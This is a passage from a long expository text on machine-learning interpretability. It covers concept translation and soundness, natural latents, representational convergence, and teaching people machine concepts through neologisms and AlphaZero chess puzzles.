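Barbiero and colleagues take their definition of a concept from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that groups objects by the properties they share. A concept pairs a set of symbols with a set of objects. The objects are all those that every symbol in the set applies to, and the symbols are all those that apply to every object in the set. The table below is a slightly simplified version of their example.

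| Object | "red" | "one" | "zero" | "even" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| red 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| red apple | yes | no | no | no |
| black 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| black 0 | no | no | yes | yes |

In the table, the word "red" applies to the red 1, the red 0 and the apple, and it is the only word that applies to all three. Going from the word to its objects and back therefore returns "red" alone. This property is called closure, and it makes the word and its three objects a concept. The two red digits alone don't form one, because the word they share, "red", also applies to the apple.

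A translation is sound if it preserves closure on a shared set of objects, which in practice means that whenever a word applies to one of these objects, its translation does too. If the shared objects are a red 0 and a red 1, translating "red" into Latin as *rubrum* ("red") is sound, because *rubrum* applies to both. Translating it as *unum* ("one") is not sound, because *unum* doesn't apply to the 0. On this account, two words share a meaning if they apply to the same things, or, in philosophers' terms, if they have the same extension.

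Barbiero and colleagues point out that a sound translation can still leave a model's variables with the wrong names. Suppose a model's variable *unum* ("one") responds to pictures of 0, and its variable *nulla* ("zero") responds to pictures of 1. If the translation turns *unum* into "zero" and *nulla* into "one", the two routes around the square agree every time. But someone who reads Latin and trusts the names will misunderstand every explanation that uses them. They conclude that choosing the right names requires additional information. One can train the model on a fixed set of named concepts, or compare its variables with human concepts after training and relabel them.

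### Four symmetries

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) develops the account into four requirements. It calls them symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under some transformation.

1. Inference equivariance means that the two routes around the square agree, so the user can predict the model's outputs.
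2. Information invariance means that the model keeps what matters for the answer and drops the rest of the input.
3. Concept-closure invariance means that translated words still apply to the same objects.
4. Structural invariance means that the model combines its concepts in a way the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

They hypothesise that these four are enough to define interpretability, and conclude that being able to predict a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)". Predicting the outputs doesn't solve the problem of too many inputs, show which translations are sound, or mean that the user understands how the model works inside.

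Their example for the fourth requirement is a model that tends to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student can think only in weighted sums, in which each input adds a fixed amount to a score. To match the model, the student's score must be high when either input is on alone, and low when neither or both are on. But in any weighted sum, the two scores that should be high add up to the same total as the two that should be low, so no choice of weights works. A researcher can also use a correction that applies only when both inputs are on. Adding 1 for each input that is on, and subtracting 2 when both are, gives a score of 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

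The example doesn't quite support the conclusion, because the student can't predict the model's answers. It would need to involve someone who predicts well but still doesn't understand, such as a student who has memorised the four answers without knowing how the model combines its inputs.

The example also assumes that someone knows how the student and the researcher think. Kevin Murphy, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, has claimed that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can be universal and still depend on the user, because it can include the user's possible mental models. But they take those mental models as given. Name transfer has a similar gap, because nobody has defined which maps a person can simulate.

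### Concepts that cover the same objects

If words share a meaning whenever they apply to the same objects, then whether two words share a meaning depends on which objects are in the collection. In the table above, which follows the paper's own example, "zero" and "even" both apply to exactly the two zeros, so "zero" isn't a concept by itself in this collection. Translating "zero" as *par*, Latin for "even", would count as sound, and the mistake would appear only when someone added a 2 to the collection, since 2 is even but not zero.

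*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives a more natural example. If a collection of fruit contains cherries but no strawberries, every "red fruit" in it is also a "circular fruit". As with the red sports cars, the labels can't show whether a "red fruit" variable responds to color or roundness. If it responds to roundness, it will misclassify strawberries.

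The theorem's assumptions don't prevent this mistake. The concepts have to be lossless, but if redness and roundness always coincide, a variable for either one carries the same information about the answer. Soundness would rule out the mistake if the shared objects included everything the model might ever see. But the 2025 definition requires only at least one shared object, and people usually find a translation by matching the model's concepts to human labels on the available data.

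The 2026 paper defines concept alignment in a way that has the same limit. Alignment there means working out which parameters of the model are probable, given the human labels. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(round | labels) / *p*(red | labels) = [*p*(labels | round) / *p*(labels | red)] × [*p*(round) / *p*(red)],

where "round" and "red" are the hypotheses that the variable tracks roundness or redness. If the two properties coincide in every labelled picture, both hypotheses predict the labels equally well, and the first ratio on the right is 1. More pictures of the same kind won't change the odds, and only a prior preference can favour redness.

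Raman and colleagues prove that a detector can often get a concept right by using other concepts as clues, even if those clues are sometimes missing or wrong. Suppose there are *s* clues, each of which is present with probability at least *β* and, when present, indicates the right value with probability at least 1 − *α*. Their bound on the detector's error is *α* + (1 − *β*)ˢ, whose second term in effect treats the clues as independent. With five clues, each present in half the pictures and right 95 per cent of the time when present, the bound is about 0.08, so the detector could match about 92 per cent of the labels without using the property it is named after.

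Raman and colleagues found signs that a bottleneck model trained on photographs of birds was predicting concepts partly from parts of the bird that those concepts don't describe. Blacking out the part a concept describes changed the concept's value by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, hiding the tail left the prediction for tail colour unchanged, and the researchers think the model inferred the colour from the body or head.

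This evidence counts against a claim in the 2026 paper, which shares two authors with Raman's. The paper claims that bottleneck models guarantee concept closure by construction because they have to use the user's concepts. Training on a user's labels gives the variables the user's names, but the bird model's variables also relied on parts of the bird that their names don't refer to.

When Raman and colleagues trained models on more combinations of concepts, pictures with the same true value for a concept got more similar predictions. But even when they trained models on simple drawings in which the shape in one place was independent of the shapes elsewhere, the predictions could still depend on the wrong part of the drawing. The deepest models identified every shape correctly, yet specially designed changes to the rest of the drawing could push a prediction almost from one extreme to the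 other.

### Changing one concept at a time

A green cherry would reveal whether a variable tracks redness or roundness. If the collection doesn't contain one, someone can make one by editing a picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed an early measure based on such changes. For a classifier *f*, a concept *C* and an image *I*, the causal concept effect is

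E[*f*(*I*) | *do*(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | *do*(*C* = 0)],

the average difference in the classifier's output between images that someone has given the concept and images from which they have removed it.

To show why this matters, they trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar didn't change its answer, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, which relies on correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

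Many real changes are harder to make than recolouring a drawn bar. Measuring how a doctor's sex affects a classifier would require replacing each man in the photographs with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximated such changes with a network that generates pictures, but they warn that it can learn the same coincidences from its training data. For example, a network generating a picture of a bicycle may add a car because the two often appear together. Goyal and colleagues' definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, which fails when concepts exclude each other.

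*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, avoids the problem by specifying the whole process that generates the data. Its designers can then change one concept, keep all the background factors fixed, and compare an explanation with the resulting change in the model's prediction. This gives exact answers, but only for data whose causes the designers chose.

These measures show whether a concept affects a model's final answer. Finding out what a variable named "red" means requires making the same changes and measuring that variable instead of the answer, as in name transfer. The 2026 paper also counts overwriting the variable inside the model as an intervention, but this shows only how the answer depends on the variable.

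Inference equivariance allows such tests, because the two routes have to agree for every input, including edited pictures. Donald ran a test of this kind when he turned the wheel and learned how his thermostat worked. Since nobody can check 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, it makes sense to begin with those that show one concept without another that usually accompanies it. A single green cherry can rule out a translation that is consistent with a million red ones, but someone has to think of trying it, as with the matt red paint.

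## Shared meaning guaranteed by structure in the world

A green cherry can show whether a variable tracks redness or roundness because it is round but not red. The philosopher W. V. Quine described differences in meaning that no example could reveal. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist studying a completely unfamiliar language, whose speakers say "gavagai" when they see a rabbit. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "gavagai" might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts, so speakers would accept "gavagai" in the same situations whichever they meant. Quine thinks the linguist settles on "rabbit" by assuming that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

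Quine holds that observable behaviour is the only evidence about what words mean, and that even all of it fits more than one translation (*Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013). This is called the indeterminacy of translation. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relates it to underdetermination, the claim that scientific theories can differ on what exists and still predict all the same observations. The article also discusses David Lewis's view that some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, and are therefore better candidates for what our words mean.

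In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use mathematics to ask what the world would have to be like for two observers' internal variables to correspond. They accept that two models can make identical predictions with very different internal variables, but point out that people manage to communicate. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word.

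### Two hidden variables for the same observations

They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The data come in at least two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two patches of a picture. Each observer explains the data with a latent variable, one they don't observe directly. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible observation, but their latent variables may be completely different. When can Alice be sure that the value of Bob's variable determines the value of hers?

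The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable *Λ* mediates between the parts if it accounts for all the dependence between them. For someone who knows its value, seeing one part gives no further information about the other:

*p*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *p*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) × *p*(*X*₂ | *Λ*)

A latent variable is redundant if each part alone reveals it, so that *Λ* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, because any one patch shows it. But colour doesn't necessarily mediate between the patches, because in a badly lit picture they may all look dim, which the colour of the paint doesn't explain.

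The temperature of a gas in a fixed container has both properties, at least approximately. At equilibrium, the molecules in any one chunk of the gas give a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no further information about chunks that aren't too close to it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

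In an invented example that has exactly these properties, a machine prints tickets in pairs. The two tickets in a pair share a random five-digit booking number, and each has its own random five-digit serial number.

| Variable | Mediates between the tickets | Redundant across the tickets |
|---|---|---|
| booking number | yes | yes |
| first digit of the booking number | no | yes |
| everything on the first ticket | yes | no |
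| first ticket's serial number | no | no |

Only the booking number is a natural latent, because it appears on both tickets and accounts for everything they share. Its first digit also appears on both, but it leaves the other four shared digits unexplained. The full contents of the first ticket include the whole booking number, so they also explain what the tickets share, but they include a serial number that nobody can read from the second ticket.

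### Why Alice can rely on a natural latent

In the table, anyone who knows a variable that mediates can work out every variable that is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this is always true. To see why, suppose Bob has a variable that mediates between two patches of the bicycle picture, but one of its values leaves open whether the bicycle is red or blue. Given that value, the left patch could be red, and the right patch could be blue. Because the patches are independent given Bob's variable, both could happen at once. But colour is redundant, so the patches always show the same colour. Bob's variable must therefore determine the colour.

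A version of the result holds when the conditions are only approximately true. If *R* is the redundant variable and *Λ* the mediator, then

*H*(*R* | *Λ*) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *Λ*) + *H*(*R* | *X*₁) + *H*(*R* | *X*₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about *R* that remains for someone who knows *Λ*. The terms on the right measure how much dependence between the parts remains given *Λ*, and how much uncertainty about *R* remains after seeing each part alone. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof using entropy and mutual information.

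The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate between the parts. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of whichever mediator Bob uses if and only if hers is a natural latent.

If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, suppose her variable is a function of Bob's whichever mediator he uses. He could use *X*₁, the first part of the data, which mediates trivially because someone who already knows *X*₁ can't learn anything more about it from *X*₂. Then *X*₁ alone must determine her variable. He could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine it too. Her variable is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates by assumption, it is natural.

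Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out how much the guarantee depends on these assumptions. If Alice's variable didn't have to mediate, she could use one that always equals 7, which is a function of anything Bob might have. The guarantee also has to cover every possible Bob. If Alice and one Bob both happened to use *X*₁, they could translate perfectly, but another Bob might use *X*₂.

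When both observers have natural latents over the same parts, each latent is a function of the other, so the two carry the same information. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable and the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information. Wentworth and Lorell think this gives many kinds of minds a reason to use natural latents. A system that must predict one part of the world from another with limited capacity would tend to keep only what the parts share, and a system that can't rely on any single input would tend to track information that every input contains. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

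In an explanation, Alice could be the model and Bob the reader. If the model's explanation uses natural latents, a reader whose concepts mediate between the same parts has the information needed to work out the values of those latents.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate result with Carol, who flips a biased coin 1,000 times and records the median, then does the same again. Heads count as 1 and tails as 0, so the median shows which side came up more often. Carol considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely.

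The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant. The first batch reveals it exactly, but the second batch may have a different median if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first median.

A rough calculation explains this number. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03. The second batch therefore leaves serious doubt about the median only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which has a probability of 0.06. In that range the uncertainty is up to 1 bit, so the average should be roughly 0.06 bits.

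Wentworth and Lorell's general bound is the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero because the first batch determines its own median, so counting them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias actually has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit before learning it.

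The median itself isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. If Carol knows only that both batches had more heads than tails, learning that the first had 900 heads would still make her expect about 900 in the second.

It is less clear whether the bias of a die qualifies. Wentworth and Lorell describe it as an approximate natural latent because two halves of a long series of rolls give approximately the same estimate of it. Their formal condition is stricter, since each half must leave almost no uncertainty about the variable. A finite number of rolls can't determine the bias exactly, so it can meet this condition only if it is rounded. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover but leaves more of the dependence between the halves unexplained.

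A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, requires only that once someone has seen one part, the other adds almost no information about the variable. Neither part has to determine the variable on its own. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, one meeting the stricter definition also exists, with a comparable error. Harwood and Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours.

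About a year after the failed proof, Lorell announced a new one in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He developed it with language models and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. It shows that moving to the stricter definition multiplies the total error by at most 1,771. Later work reduced this bound to 96, and numerical searches suggest that the true factor is around 2. A total error of 0.02 bits could grow to only 0.04 bits with a factor of 2, but to 1.92 bits with a factor of 96, which is a useless bound for a yes-or-no concept because its entropy is at most 1 bit.

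### What the guarantee requires and what it leaves open

Natural latents often don't exist. An exact one requires a feature that can be determined from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, and the parts must be independent once that feature is fixed. Suppose *X*₁ is a car's shape and *X*₂ its colour, in the collection where five of the 50 sports cars are blue and five of the 50 family cars are red. Shape and colour are strongly related, but neither determines the other. Neither a constant nor a copy of the shape is close to a natural latent here. The constant is perfectly redundant but leaves all 0.53 bits of mutual information between shape and colour unexplained. The copy mediates perfectly, but knowing the colour leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

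A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made a related point about human concepts: people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. For example, whether a knee hurts matters a great deal to the patient, but an x-ray may leave it uncertain.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly in their predictions. Small errors in mediation or redundancy cause only small errors in the result, but a reply on the paper's behalf in the *Natural Latents* discussion acknowledges that small disagreements about the observations can sometimes make the result fail. This is a serious limitation, since a person and a neural network won't give every picture exactly the same probability. The same reply mentions a version of the theory that is robust to such disagreements. It is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short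 computer programs.

Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way. The left and right halves of a photograph of a bicycle share both the bicycle's colour and the lighting. Two photographs of the same bicycle, one taken at noon and the other at dusk, share the colour but not the lighting. A variable that mediates between the halves therefore has to include the lighting, while one that mediates between the two photographs doesn't. Observers who divide their experience differently may arrive at different natural latents, even in the same world.

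When all the assumptions hold, Alice knows that her variable is some function of Bob's, but not which function or whether anyone can compute it. If Bob's latent variable is a complete record of the molecules in one chunk of gas, the temperature is a function of it, but Bob may never have calculated or named it. He could also store the temperature in encrypted form, which would take impractically long to decrypt without the key. The function also need not preserve the order of values, so this guarantee is much weaker than the monotonic one-to-one matching that name transfer requires.

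The proof shows that the guarantee holds even if Bob has formed no concepts. His latent variable can be just one part of the data, and Alice's natural latent is still a function of it. So the guarantee applies equally to a network that has learned about temperature and one that merely copies its input. Finding a usable concept in a network would require limiting how complicated the function can be, as in the earlier comparison of untrained language models with an algorithm.

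The theorem also doesn't solve Quine's "gavagai" problem. A variable for "there is a rabbit here" and one for "there is an attached rabbit part here" have the same value in every scene, so each is a function of the other. The theorem deals only with information, and both variables carry the same information, so it can't distinguish them. This may not matter much to someone reading an explanation, because both translations lead to the same expectations about every picture, but it is still a problem for theories of what words refer to.

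Wentworth and Lorell suggest that observers could use words for natural latents, but concede that they would still have to work out which word refers to which latent. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a different account, in which an observer divides their experience into parts and any missing part must be recoverable from the others. In this account, a small "seed", such as a few examples of an avocado, lets another observer reconstruct a concept from their own experience. The seed can be small only if the two observers have similar experience. Explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes much longer than translating the word for people who have. Hu also expects concepts to change with new experience, as "planet" did when astronomers excluded Pluto.

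It is unclear how directly this applies to current AI systems. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a way to connect a network's internal model with a person's. But in the LessWrong discussion, an author warns that anyone applying the work directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused".

### Do separately trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks tend to develop similar internal representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the best-known version of this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They surveyed examples of different networks converging in how they represent data, then compared vision models with language models and found that the two kinds measure the distances between items more similarly as they get larger. They hypothesize that networks are converging on a shared statistical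 model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

Researchers often measure this similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. Suppose 1,000 photographs have captions. A vision model turns each photograph into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For a photograph of a zebra, researchers can list the ten photographs with the closest vectors, then the ten captions whose vectors are closest to that of the zebra's caption. If four of the listed photographs have their captions on the second list, the overlap is 0.4. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.01 on average. The method doesn't require the models to have matching variables, or even the same number of them.

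*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) presents the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but reports that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to and that different measures give inconsistent results. Researchers have also looked for convergence beyond vision and language, in comparisons with brain activity (*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 2025) and in models that predict how an environment responds to actions (*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, 2026).

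*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) presents the main challenge. It found that the usual similarity scores can rise with model size even without real convergence. One reason is that researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report a summary such as the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the larger models have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to see how much similarity chance alone would produce.

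*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, measures that compare whole representations, such as centred kernel alignment, largely stopped growing with model size, but neighbour overlap still grew. Larger models matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours. If this is right, two models might both place a zebra closer to a horse than to a bus but differ in how much closer. The paper also cautions that the measures differ in what they compare, so the contrast isn't simply between small and large scales.

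Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*, after experiments on dozens of vision and language models. They show that the trend in centred kernel alignment can disappear because the correction is applied to the highest score over layers, so it is still unclear whether whole representations converge. But they also argue that the original hypothesis claims much more than its evidence supports, because neighbour overlap is one of the weaker ways two representations can agree.

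*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that apparent agreement between models may partly reflect spurious correlations, which become easier to find as the space of possible correlations grows. The objection draws on the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a variable responds to horses and sometimes to cows on dark nights. It could mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it could correctly represent "horse or cow on a dark night". A similarity score doesn't show which, so the paper proposes looking at how a system uses its representations to carry out a task.

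Even if models agreed on every distance, their individual variables might not match anyone's concepts. Suppose one network represents cars by their redness and gloss, while another uses the sum and the difference of those two values, each divided by √2. The distances between cars are the same in both networks, so their neighbour lists match. But both of the second network's variables mix redness with gloss, so neither could properly be called "red".

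Networks can also agree because they learned from the same coincidences. Two networks trained on the original collection of red sports cars and blue family cars could both sort by shape alone. Their neighbour lists would then match, even though neither network detects red.

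## The view that people must learn the machine's concepts

Two networks can also share a concept that no person has a word for. The accounts so far concern whether a machine's variable matches a concept that a person already has. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, argue that some machine concepts match no word we have. If they are right, people will have to learn new concepts to understand machines, and giving those concepts familiar names will hide how they differ from ours.

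### Concepts that only machines have

In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim draws two overlapping circles. *H* contains everything people in general have concepts for, and *M* contains everything machines have concepts for. Kim thinks researchers, including her, have spent years forcing *M* into *H*, and that they should study *M* − *H*, which contains what machines have concepts for and people don't. Her example is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised everyone, and AlphaGo won. Kim says players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but still can't generalise from it.

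Kim compares the gap between people and machines to one between cultures. The Korean word *jeong* means an affection that is more than liking and less than love, is never romantic, and grows only with time. To explain it properly, she would have to tell the listener a lot about Korean culture. She expects the gap with machines to be wider, since people and machines don't even share things like having a family or wanting to survive.

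Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use this picture to argue for neologisms, or new words. They expect even concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose value tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name may lead people to assume that the unit would treat a sarcastic review as they would. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim prefer to call the concept *sentiment*ₘ, with the *m* for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. They think researchers want to find human-like things in networks and so need the reminder.

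They also like words because words are neither too exact nor too vague. Nobody needs a word for the precise position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Similarly, a complete record of a network's operations is too exact, and a list of its inputs and outputs is too vague. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat".

One objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that machines that outperform people are likely to have more concepts that we lack. The evidence on convergence doesn't settle this, since much of it compares networks with one another rather than with people. Human and machine concepts do overlap to some extent, though. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the activations of a program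 that had never seen a human game.

Another objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language could convey any machine concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but point out how hard conversation would be if we had to describe a house every time we meant one. This concession leaves them claiming only that some machine concepts have no *short* human name, which is much weaker than claiming that human language can't express them.

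### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether new words can carry concepts between people and language models. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network takes as input. To teach a model a word for flattering answers, the researchers

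1. add a new word to the vocabulary and start its embedding as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "single";
2. write many questions that end by asking for an answer of the new kind, and pair each with a flattering answer and an ordinary one;
3. adjust the new embedding until the flattering answers become more likely and the ordinary ones less likely.

Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent. The training never includes a definition. The model can process the new word in its input but can't generate it.

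Hewitt and colleagues taught seven such words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, using 700 questions with three sets of answers each. They then tried the words on 100 new questions and measured how far each one moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples, as a percentage of the gap. Gemma's answers normally averaged 787 words and the "short" examples averaged 90, so a taught word that reduced the average to about 439 would score 50 per cent.

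The table shows these scores and the results of a second test, described below, in which the researchers replaced the new word with the model's own account of it.

| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Model's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
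| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The words worked well except for long answers. On five of the concepts, they closed 101 per cent of the gap on average, while showing Gemma ten examples in the prompt closed 46 per cent. But the average fell to 75 per cent when the requests were phrased in more varied ways, and to 52 per cent when the researchers asked for two concepts at once. Training on more phrasings raised these figures to 96 and 76 per cent. The score for pairs matters because one of the main arguments for inventing words is that they can be combined.

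The second test begins by asking the model what its new word means, which Hewitt and colleagues call self-verbalization. Gemma could often answer, although it had been given only examples. It described answers of the "wrong" kind as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". For the long descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised the replies as an instruction. In plug-in evaluation, they gave Gemma this instruction in place of the new word and checked whether its behaviour changed in the same way.

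The highest score in the table shows a weakness of this check. The training examples for "wrong answer" were factually wrong or otherwise badly flawed. The description that scored 127 per cent is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. The judge, another language model, rated how wrong each answer was, so gibberish could score highly. Someone who read the description would expect gibberish, not a false date stated confidently. A description can therefore pass the check without having the same meaning as the word.

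The oddest result came from an early experiment with the new word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for synonyms, Gemma's response falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and offered "lack". The researchers then asked for "a lack answer", and Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, while Gemini-2.5-Flash's median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt adds in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that "lack" reproduces the new word's terse tone, which a direct request for a single sentence doesn't.

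Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The example is good evidence for their premise, because a person who read the word in Gemma's account would probably not have guessed that it meant brevity. The gap may not be large, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also leave things out. The example also makes self-verbalization harder to trust. If ordinary English words can mean something different to the model, a description made of those words needs translating too.

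Some of the other synonyms may partly reflect the words that training started from. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Hewitt acknowledges that nobody has established when self-verbalization works.

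Most of these concepts were also human ones, for which English already has words. Two experiments came closer to *M* − *H*. In one, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had an earlier Gemma model score its own answers and trained a word on the difference between its highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for "extremely" good answers in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not" good ones. Its usual score was 4. In the other, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a Gemini model would find more probable. Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the word and 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt. These results show that a word can refer to something a machine computes. Neither experiment tested whether a person had learned the concept.

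### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did test people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line of play it preferred with those along a line it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a direction *v* in the activations that was at least as strongly present at every step *t* of the preferred line:

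*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

Here *z*ₜ is the list of activations at step *t*. For plans that avoid something, the method reverses the inequality. Many directions may satisfy the inequality, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions on which two AlphaZero versions of slightly different strength disagreed.

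Most of the directions were no use for teaching. For each one, the researchers collected other positions in which it separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 175 out of every 10,000 would pass both filters.

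The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's play with human play, which doesn't fully reflect what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

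| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two afterwards.

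A study of four players can't show much about people in general, and Schut and colleagues present theirs as a proof of concept. Even if scores were as likely to fall as to rise, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four players improved. The average gain across the concepts was 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if the 13 concepts are the sample, the counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest.

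A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied a random selection of AlphaZero's moves for comparison, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They did run the control on the AI student, which learned much less from random positions.

It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. They were given puzzles but no name or description for any concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what two of the puzzles for the same concept have in common. The study gives some support to the claim that experts can learn from *M* − *H* through examples alone, but Schut and colleagues expect that other fields may need new language.

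### When a missing concept distorts the known ones

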